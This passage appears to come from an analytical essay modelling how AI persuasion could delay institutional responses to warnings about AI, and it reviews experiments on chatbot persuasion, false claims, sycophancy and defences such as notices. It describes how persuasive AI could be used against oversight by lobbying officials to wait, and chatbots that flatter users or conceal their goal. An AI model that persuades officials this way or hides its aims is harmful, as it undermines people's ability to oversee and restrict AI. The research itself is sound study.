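The gain is smaller than the loss, though. Over six months, raising p by 0.1 adds 14 percentage points to the chance of responding, whereas lowering it by 0.1 removes 27. If persuasion is equally likely to do either, the average chance of responding is 68%, down from 74%. This asymmetry almost disappears when institutions are slow. If p starts at 0.02, the chance over six months is 11%, and moving p by 0.01 in either direction changes it by between five and six points. If warnings mostly go unheeded anyway, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, persuasion could raise the chance of a response by about as much as it could lower it.

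Persuasive warnings can also reduce trust. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, whose motivating example is the World Health Organization's alerts, models an agency that privately receives early information about recurring harmful events. The agency has to weigh getting a proper response today against keeping its reputation for accurate information, which it will need to get a response next time.

To illustrate the trade-off with the invented numbers, suppose an agency overstates one warning, which raises p to 0.3, but the overstatement becomes known and p falls to 0.1 for the next warning. If both intervals last six months, the agency can expect 1.35 timely responses out of two. With p at 0.2 for both warnings, it could have expected 1.48.

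### Does every domain lose time?

A broad version of the argument is that persuasion shortens the warning interval in every other risk domain. This scope matters because a society has to respond to all of its dangers. Suppose three domains have six-month intervals, and success in one doesn't affect the others. The chance of responding in time to all three is 40% if p is 0.2 and 10% if p is 0.1.

Whether every domain loses time depends on how persuasion interferes. The table shows what six months and 24 months are worth under different assumptions, all starting from p = 0.2.

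| What persuasion does | Worth of 6 months | Worth of 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Halves p throughout the interval | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| Adds a fixed delay of three months | 3 | 21 |
| Cannot affect the response, because a rule agreed beforehand triggers it | 6 | 24 |
| Halves p, but has only a 10% chance of reaching the deciding group | 5.6 | 19.7 |
| Halves p, but only from six months after the warning | 6 | 14.5 |

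A fixed delay is the right assumption if opponents can force a hearing, a second round of tests or a lawsuit that takes about the same time whatever the danger. Every domain then loses the same number of months, but the chance of a timely response falls much more in the domain with the short warning interval (from 74% to 49%) than in the one with the long interval (from 99.5% to 99.1%). A domain with an interval of less than three months loses all of it.

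The time a measure needs to take effect must also be subtracted from the interval, even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. If network operators need three months to install a repair, a six-month interval leaves three months for deciding, and halving p then reduces the chance of deciding in time from 49% to 27%.

### Rules agreed beforehand

In principle, an automatic trigger removes the loss entirely. *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015), written for the US Army Corps of Engineers, recommends that dam operators and local officials agree in advance on written thresholds, so that a given water level or a growing sinkhole leads to a set instruction with less delay. It notes that water levels are easier to identify than signs that the structure itself may fail. Thresholds for AI capability are probably more like the structural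 signs, so people could still dispute whether one has been crossed.

A rule can also exist but be too hard to use in practice. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined how OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, sets standards. OSHA can issue emergency standards for urgent hazards, but by the time of the audit it had issued none since 1983 because it found the evidence the law requires too hard to compile.

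Deadlines set by Congress or the courts seem to have worked better. Nine of the 58 standards in the audit had them, and those took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. Part of the difference may come from which standards got deadlines, and Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures. Even so, 55 months is far longer than either interval in the model.

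### Small groups and late arrivals

If the people who decide are few and hard to reach, the persuader may never get to them. If the persuader has a 10% chance of reaching them, the chance of a timely response over six months falls only from 74% to 71%. The 24-month interval loses a larger share of its months than the shorter one because a response within 24 months was almost certain, so even a rare disruption accounts for most of the remaining risk. Its chance of a timely response still falls by less than one percentage point.

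The order in which capabilities arrive can reverse the result. If strongly persuasive systems appear six months after the warning, a six-month interval will already have ended, so they can shorten only the long one. AI systems can already persuade people, so this applies mainly to stronger forms of persuasion that may come later, such as the trusted companion that Barnes described.

The claim that persuasion shortens the interval in "every domain" therefore holds only under fairly demanding conditions. In each domain, the response to a warning sign has to depend on human judgement, and persuasion has to reach the people judging before the interval closes. Even then, the domains lose the same proportion of their time only if persuasion lowers the response hazard by the same factor in each. There is little reason to expect that, since a handful of health officials might decide on a biological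 danger and a whole legislature on a limit to autonomous systems.

### How fast institutions act

If p is 0.2, the average wait is five months. Most institutions that researchers have studied take much longer, though emergency managers are much faster.

*Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (Sorensen and Mileti, 2018) reconstructs the evacuation below the Oroville Dam in California in February 2017. At about 2 p.m. on 12 February, geologists worried that erosion would undermine the emergency spillway and estimated that the erosion would reach its base in two hours. People at the top of the dam discussed when the situation should count as an emergency and who had the power to declare one. Photographs reached the incident commander at about 3 p.m.

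At a meeting that began at 3:30, a dam safety official recommended evacuation. The county sheriff asked, "Can anyone here give me a reason not to evacuate?" Nobody gave one, and he made the decision at about 3:50. The first public evacuation message went out at 4:21, after the estimated two hours had passed. Officials further downstream sent theirs later, the last at 6:49, but the spillway held.

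Nobody was trying to talk the sheriff out of it. The delay came from missing flood maps, plans and prewritten messages, which supports the view that warnings lose time even when nobody argues against them. But his question required anyone who wanted to wait to justify waiting, which shows how a small group can protect itself.

The public also adds a delay. According to Mileti and Sorensen's guide, people usually react to a warning with denial at first, and they look for confirmation before acting. Better information shortens this delay but never removes it. Researchers can fit curves to how quickly people act, and the Oroville data strongly supported these curves for short events. Sorensen and Mileti say that events lasting more than four hours need further work, so the curves can't simply be extended to an interval of months.

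Regulation is the closer comparison for new technology. The OSHA standards that the GAO studied took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to about 19 years. OSHA is a slow example, since its process takes about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012).

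*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) measured the time between the first published report of a harmful reaction to a medicine and the medicine's first withdrawal in any country. The table converts these times into a monthly chance of withdrawal, assuming that chance is constant over time.

| Response | Measured time | Monthly chance |
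|---|---|---|
| New OSHA standard | 93 months (mean) | 1.1% |
| New OSHA standard with a deadline from Congress or a court | 55 months (mean) | 1.8% |
| Withdrawal of a medicine | 6 years (median) | 1.0% |
| Withdrawal of a medicine launched after 1960 | 3 years (median) | 1.9% |

These figures probably make institutions look faster than they are, since they include only finished OSHA standards and withdrawn medicines. OSHA had been working on a silica standard since 1997 and still hadn't finished it when the GAO published its report.

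Numbers this low change one of the model's main results. With p at 1.9%, the chance of responding within six months is only 10.9%, and halving p reduces it to 5.6%. Over 24 months, halving p reduces the chance from 36.9% to 20.5%. The drop is three times as large in the long domain as in the short one, because a slow institution would probably have missed the short deadline anyway. The claim that persuasion is most dangerous where time is shortest therefore holds only if somebody can respond within months. A company restricting its own model might manage that, but an agency that writes rules as slowly as OSHA does would not.

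### Is the monthly chance constant?

The medicine data also allow a rough test of whether p stays the same each month. If it did, a median of six years would imply that a quarter of withdrawals came within about two and a half years and another quarter after more than twelve. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the real quartiles were one year and fifteen, so withdrawal times were more spread out than a constant chance predicts. Some dangers were probably easy to agree on, while others took much longer. A response that doesn't come early may therefore be less likely to come at all, and the last year of a long interval is worth less than the first.

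Onakpoya and colleagues also found that reports of harm came sooner after launch for newer medicines, but that earlier reports were not followed by faster action. They think this may be partly because it is difficult to establish cause. Faster detection therefore did not by itself speed up agreement and decision, the stages most open to persuasion.

### Measuring the effect of influence on speed

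The closest published analogue of the effective interval is in *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020), which examines how soon 276 episodes of civil conflict after 1989 reached the Council's formal agenda. Adding an item to the agenda takes nine of the fifteen votes, and no member can veto it. Just under 30% of the episodes reached the agenda, and the average wait was just over three years.

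Binder and Golub estimated hazard ratios, which measure how much a factor raises or lowers the chance of reaching the agenda at any moment. A hazard ratio equals ln(1 − p′) / ln(1 − p), so multiplying an interval by it gives the effective interval.

Some of the effects they found are large. When a permanent member of the Council bordered the country in conflict, the hazard was 80% lower, which would make six months equivalent to 1.2 months. Greater differences in general outlook among the elected members cut the hazard by about 35%, making six months equivalent to 3.9. When four or more elected members had an alliance with the country, the hazard more than tripled, and six months would be equivalent to almost 19. These are effects of interests and alliances, not persuasion, but they suggest that a ratio of 0.47 isn't extreme for a small political body.

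Some of these results are uncertain. *Selective Attention*, a study of Council deliberations from 1989 to 2019, found that conflicts over which members have divergent interests are more likely to reach the agenda, so disagreement may sometimes speed things up. The effects also changed over time: having one permanent member as an ally made no detectable difference for the first 190 days and then cut the hazard by 63%, while disagreement among the permanent members slowed the Council at first, but in most of Binder and Golub's models this effect disappeared within about three and a half months. Persuasion would therefore have its full effect on short warning intervals if it behaves like the disagreement, but not if it behaves like the alliance, whose effect comes later.

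Records of past responses can provide values for p and show how it changes over time, and procedural timetables can provide the fixed delays. OSHA, for example, took 39 months on average just to turn a proposed standard into a final one. These sources can't provide W, because it depends on how fast a new technology spreads.

The most important missing number is p′. Estimating it would take a dataset like Binder and Golub's that also recorded how much persuasion the decision-makers had faced. Binder and Golub did not record that, and neither did the researchers who studied dams, medicines and workplace rules. Experiments on persuasion measure its effect, but in percentage points of agreement among ordinary participants. Those points do not convert into a monthly chance of action at a fixed rate, partly because a small shift matters mainly when a vote is close.

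## Experiments on changing opinions and actions

Randomised experiments have measured how far one conversation with an AI system moves a person's opinion, how much of the change lasts, and whether the person then acts on it. They can't supply the monthly chance of action that the model lacks.

In most of these experiments, volunteers rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a chatbot that tries to persuade them, and rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group chats about something unrelated instead. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points (pp). An average effect of 10 pp could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in ten moved all the way from 0 to 100.

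### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the contest in which AI beat canvassers and champion debaters. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the researchers have since added a follow-up survey. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Three of the experiments covered ten UK policy questions. A typical conversation in these lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

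The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, raised agreement by about 13 percentage points. The table gives the human persuaders' results.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
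| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, who picked the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

All but the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, and none was higher than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

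The researchers then built a tool that let 43 of the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours with the tool, the debaters used more facts, but their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them in the same experiment was still 4.1 pp.

### Why the lead vanished at human speed

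A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. So the researchers limited some of the AI systems to messages of about 55 words, each sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. These systems did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points (margin of error about ±1.7).

Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also rated the restricted AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but their ratings of how well it understood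 them fell only about half as much.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. The restriction changed length and speed together, and the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. They can't tell whether each extra claim persuades a little more, whether a longer list is simply more likely to include the one argument that works on a given person, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The set-up also slowed the humans, who couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign team with prepared answers would have some of the AI's speed, so the AI's lead may be smaller outside the experiment.

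If the number of claims is what persuades people, the setting of an argument about a warning will matter too. An official in a live chat with an assistant can receive 37 claims in 15 minutes, far more than she could check. Participants in these experiments were bad at spotting errors. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many of its claims were inaccurate. A regulator who limits every party to two pages, and gives staff a week to check them, would remove the conditions under which the AI won.

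### Donations, and what was left months later

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or about 7p per person, while talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 points, more than three times as much.

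In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the canvassing experiment received another £1 to divide about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

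So the effect of a single conversation, however persuasive, wears off within a warning interval of six months or more. Someone who wanted to delay a restriction would have to reach people shortly before the decision or reach them repeatedly. The researchers leave to future work whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

### Conversation, static text and accuracy

The idea that information is what persuades people came from an earlier, larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues.

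Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message when GPT-4o produced both, and 52% more with GPT-4.5, so the message had about two thirds of the effect of conversation or slightly more. This matters because it is much easier to show people a text than to get them to talk to a chatbot, although these participants had agreed to read theirs. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

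The study also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 pp. Changes to a model's later training could add more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 pp. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 pp to 9 pp, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. The companies that build the largest models therefore can't keep persuasive AI from a motivated group with modest resources.

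Tailoring arguments to the individual, which worries many commentators, added only 0.4 percentage points on average. Of the eight strategies the researchers gave the models, supplying facts and evidence worked best. It produced an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

Accuracy generally fell as persuasiveness rose. Across the whole study, a web-searching model checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 56% with that instruction and 70% with others. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective features would move opinions by 15.9 percentage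 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible. In the later contest with debaters, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy probably isn't fixed.

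This is a problem for honest campaigners as well. If a safety organisation used a persuasive chatbot to explain the January test result, in which a model broke into a defended network, the chatbot might persuade people but also make several false claims about the test. Opponents could then use those errors to discredit a true warning.

### Signing and giving

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act on it turn out to be different tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, gave a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

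Talking to the AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the September 2025 experiment and 19.7 percentage points more likely in the March 2026 experiment. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation about 8p more of their bonus. When they could switch the money they had raised to another charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to stay with the original one.

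The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in one experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the other. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate link, but other results also suggest that the link is weak. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for getting signatures raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the model mix all the techniques, including emotional appeals, concrete plans for acting, and small commitments that lead to larger ones.

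Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra actions came mostly from people who already did. A company that wants to stop a restriction on AI models can therefore find people who already dislike it and get them to write to their representatives. A campaign for the restriction could do the same with people who already worry about AI, who are just as open to this. Either way, the legislator hears sincere views from real citizens but may still misjudge how many others agree.

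Signing a petition takes only a minute or two, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to more demanding actions. A signature also does not lead to a decision by itself.

### Differences between models

The result also depends on which company's model people use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about two US policies, a $15 federal minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The researchers counted how many people supported each policy after the conversation, so their percentages are not directly comparable with points on a 0 to 100 scale.

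In August 2025, chatbots shifted support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of under a minute shifted it by 13.5 points. The minimum wage video was blank because of a technical fault, so the researchers estimated its effect by taking a figure from one of their earlier experiments and adjusting it to fit the new participants. This gave an estimate of 5.9 points for the video, compared with 13.6 points for the chatbots.

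In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 pp), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). These averages have wide margins of error, but Claude also ranked first in August, and Grok ranked near the bottom. The models almost never refused. Claude declined once in November to argue a single side, and no model refused in August. Companies could restrict which positions their models will promote, but they hadn't done so on these two issues.

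The experiments cast some doubt on the theory that AI persuades mainly through facts. An instruction to argue with information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. When a model rated the transcripts for ten persuasion strategies, citing named sources and numbers had no relation to how far people moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relation. The researchers didn't assign these strategies at random, so a chatbot may have suggested action to people who were already changing their minds.

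Both findings might be right, since a conversation can contain many factual claims without naming a source for any of them. But every model in the contest with debaters got the information instruction. If GPT-5.4 responds to it as badly as GPT-5 did, the AI's lead in that contest was, if anything, smaller than it could have been.

### Most people never start the conversation

The effects described so far were measured only in people who took part in experiments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that this leaves out half of the problem. To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it, and experiments pay people to receive it.

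Their own experiments, with over 10,000 participants and models from 2024 and early 2025, found chatbots about as persuasive as videos by human advocates. Both raised support for the college fees policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. The researchers then tried to recruit people outside a survey by advertising on Meta's platforms and offering $1 to anyone who talked to the chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, but only 73 of them (less than 1%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements.

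At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed votes. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than ordinary campaigning, although they estimated that changing a vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with video advertising.

That cost comparison rests on a very pessimistic assumption about videos. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest for videos, while assuming that chatbots would keep all of their effect. At $50 per thousand views and a lasting effect of 5 pp, the median answer would put the cost of a changed vote by video at about $7, which is less than the cost by chatbot.

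Newer chatbots are more persuasive than campaign advertisements, as the 2026 comparison showed, but being more persuasive doesn't by itself get more people to talk to them. This might be less of an obstacle than it was in 2025, because people now start conversations with AI for their own reasons. Hundreds of millions of people use general chatbots every week and sometimes ask about politics. Nobody has to advertise to them, and a chatbot can shift opinions even without instructions to persuade. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found such a shift after spoken conversations about feminism.

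The difficulty of getting people to see a message therefore limits a campaigner who has to find an audience much more than it limits a company whose assistant people already use. It also limits campaigners whose warnings are true.

### A 13-point effect on 5% of people

A small calculation shows how far exposure can shrink an impressive result. Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot that moves opinion by 13 pp, reaches 5% of the population, and keeps 40% of its effect after a month. The average opinion across the population then moves by:

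13 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.26 pp

After ten months, about 14% of the effect is left, or 0.09 percentage points. An ordinary opinion poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, so neither change would show up in one.

A shift of this size usually makes no difference. If 55% of voters favour a restriction on AI models and 45% oppose it, the restriction still wins. Such a shift might matter in a close vote. If 0.26% of ten million voters change sides, 26,000 votes move from one side to the other, and the gap changes by 52,000. But few decisions about AI go to a popular vote. Legislators, regulators and company executives make most of them.

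In a small deciding group, the share of people a persuader reaches can rise from 5% to 100%, and the effect may not have time to fade, since the group might vote on the day of the conversation. If each member of an 11-person committee independently has a 60% chance of voting for a restriction, it passes by majority about 75% of the time. If a persuader lowers every member's chance by 13 points, to 47%, it passes only about 42% of the time. Lowering every member's chance by 0.26 points would change the committee's odds by less than one point.

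The committee example probably overstates the danger. No experiment has shown that officials move as far as online volunteers, and members who talk to each other or to their staff would catch some errors. Someone would also have to get all 11 to talk to the chatbot. The closest evidence on the effect of knowledge comes from the contest with debaters, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more. This suggests knowledge reduces AI's advantage but doesn't remove it, though it is weak evidence of how far a well-informed person would move.

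A campaign for letters or signatures doesn't have to change average opinion. If each of the 1.1 million conversations that an advertisement might produce across the United States made signing a petition 19.7 pp more likely, as in the March 2026 experiment, the campaign would gain roughly 217,000 signatures. This number is only illustrative, since it combines results from paid British volunteers with an estimate for Americans who answer advertisements. But a campaign too small to register in a national poll could still send many messages to a few undecided legislators.

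### Experiments on AI as a topic

Two searches of preprints found no randomised experiment in which AI systems tried to change people's views on AI risk or AI regulation. The existing evidence covers only related questions.

The closest experiment to this topic is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six chatbots. The chatbots were not instructed to persuade. Of the 65 proposals, 34 were about chatbot design, such as whether chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default, or which sources they should cite. None dealt with dangers such as cyberattack or loss of control.

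The researchers compared the results with those of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens study an issue, question experts and discuss it together. On average, the chatbots moved opinions on proposals about chatbot design in the same direction as the polls had. A control group that talked to the chatbots about travel showed no such pattern. Participants' opinions on these proposals shifted by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.94 points on tax, voting and other political questions.

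That difference could mean people have less settled views about AI, though the proposals differed in other ways, and some of any shift comes from people answering slightly differently the second time. If views on AI are less settled, persuasion about AI warnings could change opinions more than persuasion about taxes, in either direction. The match with the deliberative polls is mildly encouraging, because it suggests an ordinary chatbot may move people roughly the way a careful discussion would. However, unlike the polls, the chatbot didn't bring people's views closer together.

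One of the petitions in the political-action experiments also came close to the subject of AI dangers. It was from Liberty, a British civil liberties organisation, and opposed facial recognition, so the AI was helping a campaign to restrict an AI technology. The researchers found fairly consistent effects on signing across the petitions.

The remaining evidence involves people persuading people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. After the event, the median attendee put the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment at 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts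 lowered theirs and none raised it.

The survey had no control group, the attendees chose to come, and one of its two authors was promoting the argument. Still, the contrast between newcomers and experts fits the earlier finding that AI systems were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths if listeners were unsure.

### Paid volunteers and real decisions

The most obvious difference between these experiments and everyday life is that participants were paid. They earned around £12 an hour for conversations of about ten minutes or more, and people who would never sign up for that may respond differently. Participants were also talking to strangers. An assistant that someone has used for a year might have more influence than these chatbots did, and so might a trusted colleague arguing against it. Nearly all the conversations were in text. In the study by Frantzi and colleagues,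 participants who spoke aloud to an AI did change their opinions on average, but the study had no text version for comparison.

No participant was responding to a real warning. The experiments used familiar policy questions, and people could draw on years of news and conversation to answer them. People who hear a warning about a new capability have to judge something unfamiliar, often from a technical report that few have read, while other sources dispute the warning. The chatbots in the experiments also mostly argued one side unopposed. Outside the experiments, people may know that somebody is trying to persuade them, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that a short warning about persuasion beforehand can weaken its effect.

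Above all, no institution was deciding anything. The participants didn't have to agree with one another or defend a decision, and they lost nothing by taking longer. The experiments measured opinions, signatures and small sums of money, but the argument about warning intervals is about weeks of delay. To test that argument, researchers could give a test result to several panels of officials or trained volunteers and ask each panel to decide on a restriction. Some panels, chosen at random, would also hear from an AI system that argued for waiting, and others from one that explained the danger. The researchers would record whether each panel acted and how long it took.

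## Experiments on resisting persuasion and correcting false beliefs

Researchers have used the same kind of chatbot experiment to test defences against persuasion. Some defences make people harder to persuade, and others use persuasive AI to talk people out of false beliefs. Either could save time after a warning, but people who become harder to persuade may also resist accurate messages.

### Notices and labels

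*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments by Reed Orchinik and David Rand. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a short notice explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. The chatbot argued against each participant's view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

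In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The researchers measured the average of participants' answers to four housing questions and their choice of which of two non-profit organisations should get $100. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the notice reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The researchers estimated this reduction at about two points on a 100-point scale. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

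Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot was instructed to argue, and this helped no more than the general notice. This finding is useful because a campaign that hides its purpose will not disclose its side. In the earlier example of an 11-person committee, halving the persuader's effect would raise the restriction's chance of passing from 42% to about 59%.

Telling people only that the speaker is an AI has much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much their attitudes changed.

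*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations. The researchers tested 1,500 people in the UK in July 2026, just before the EU's transparency rules for AI began to apply. A card identifying the chatbot as an AI, in the EU's label design, didn't reduce persuasion, but a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including an order to conceal its goal, did reduce it.

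Notices may also fail when an AI agrees with people instead of arguing with them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered users and endorsed their existing views. Detailed labels changed how participants saw the chatbot but didn't reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. The researchers suggest that labels affect people's considered judgement of a system, whereas flattery may work by making them feel understood. Labels may therefore not protect an official who would prefer to wait before acting on a warning and whose assistant simply agrees with her.

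### Training and attacks on a chatbot's neutrality

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried teaching people how language models work. For about 15 minutes, trained participants played the part of a model by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and picking the reply that would earn a higher reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means, and one recommended hotels and labeled some of them "featured".

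Trained participants had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean 42% fewer people were persuaded. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. The true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Nobody paid real money, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect lasted. Trained participants reported knowing more about AI, but neither that nor their trust in AI explained why they resisted better.

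The study is also a reason to be careful with tests in which one AI tries to persuade another. OpenAI had designed the money-seeking chatbot for such a test and reported success rates of up to 57%, but only 32.4% of the untrained participants in Fan and colleagues' study paid.

Telling people that a chatbot is politically biased can also make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the view that most academic economists hold. Beforehand, a quarter of participants read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Another quarter read the same claim, along with details of the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief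 executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The researchers used only true information and real photographs.

Without any such message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The stronger message made this fall 28% smaller (0.86 points), and the weaker one made it 23% smaller. Without a message, 34.4% of participants abandoned the misconception altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger message. An even-handed notice that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts had no detectable effect. The transcripts suggest that people who read the stronger message wrote more and argued back rather than losing interest.

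Opponents of a true warning could use this. They might make a chatbot's explanation of the January test less persuasive with a few accurate sentences about who owns the chatbot, without having to refute the explanation.

### The cost to accurate messages

DiGiuseppe and Robison directly measured whether distrust weakens accurate messages, because their chatbot corrected mistakes. The other studies measured this only partly or not at all.

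| Defence | Effect on accurate or worthwhile messages | General trust in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice (Orchinik and Rand) | Not measured | Fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance |
| Role-playing training (Fan and colleagues) | Fewer people gave to charity, but the sample was small | Fell by a similar amount with and without the training |
| Message about political bias (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Corrections lost up to 28% of their effect | Fell slightly |
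| Telling people the AI would try to change their minds (*Just the Facts*) | No detectable loss when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory | Measured only beforehand |

The steady level of trust in Orchinik and Rand's experiments is reassuring but inconclusive, because how much people trust an AI doesn't always match how much it influences them. *First Impressions* (2026) compared AI summaries with user reviews. Participants said they relied more on the reviews, but the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants thought. People can follow an AI they distrust, so they might also keep trusting AI in general while discounting an accurate message. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future work.

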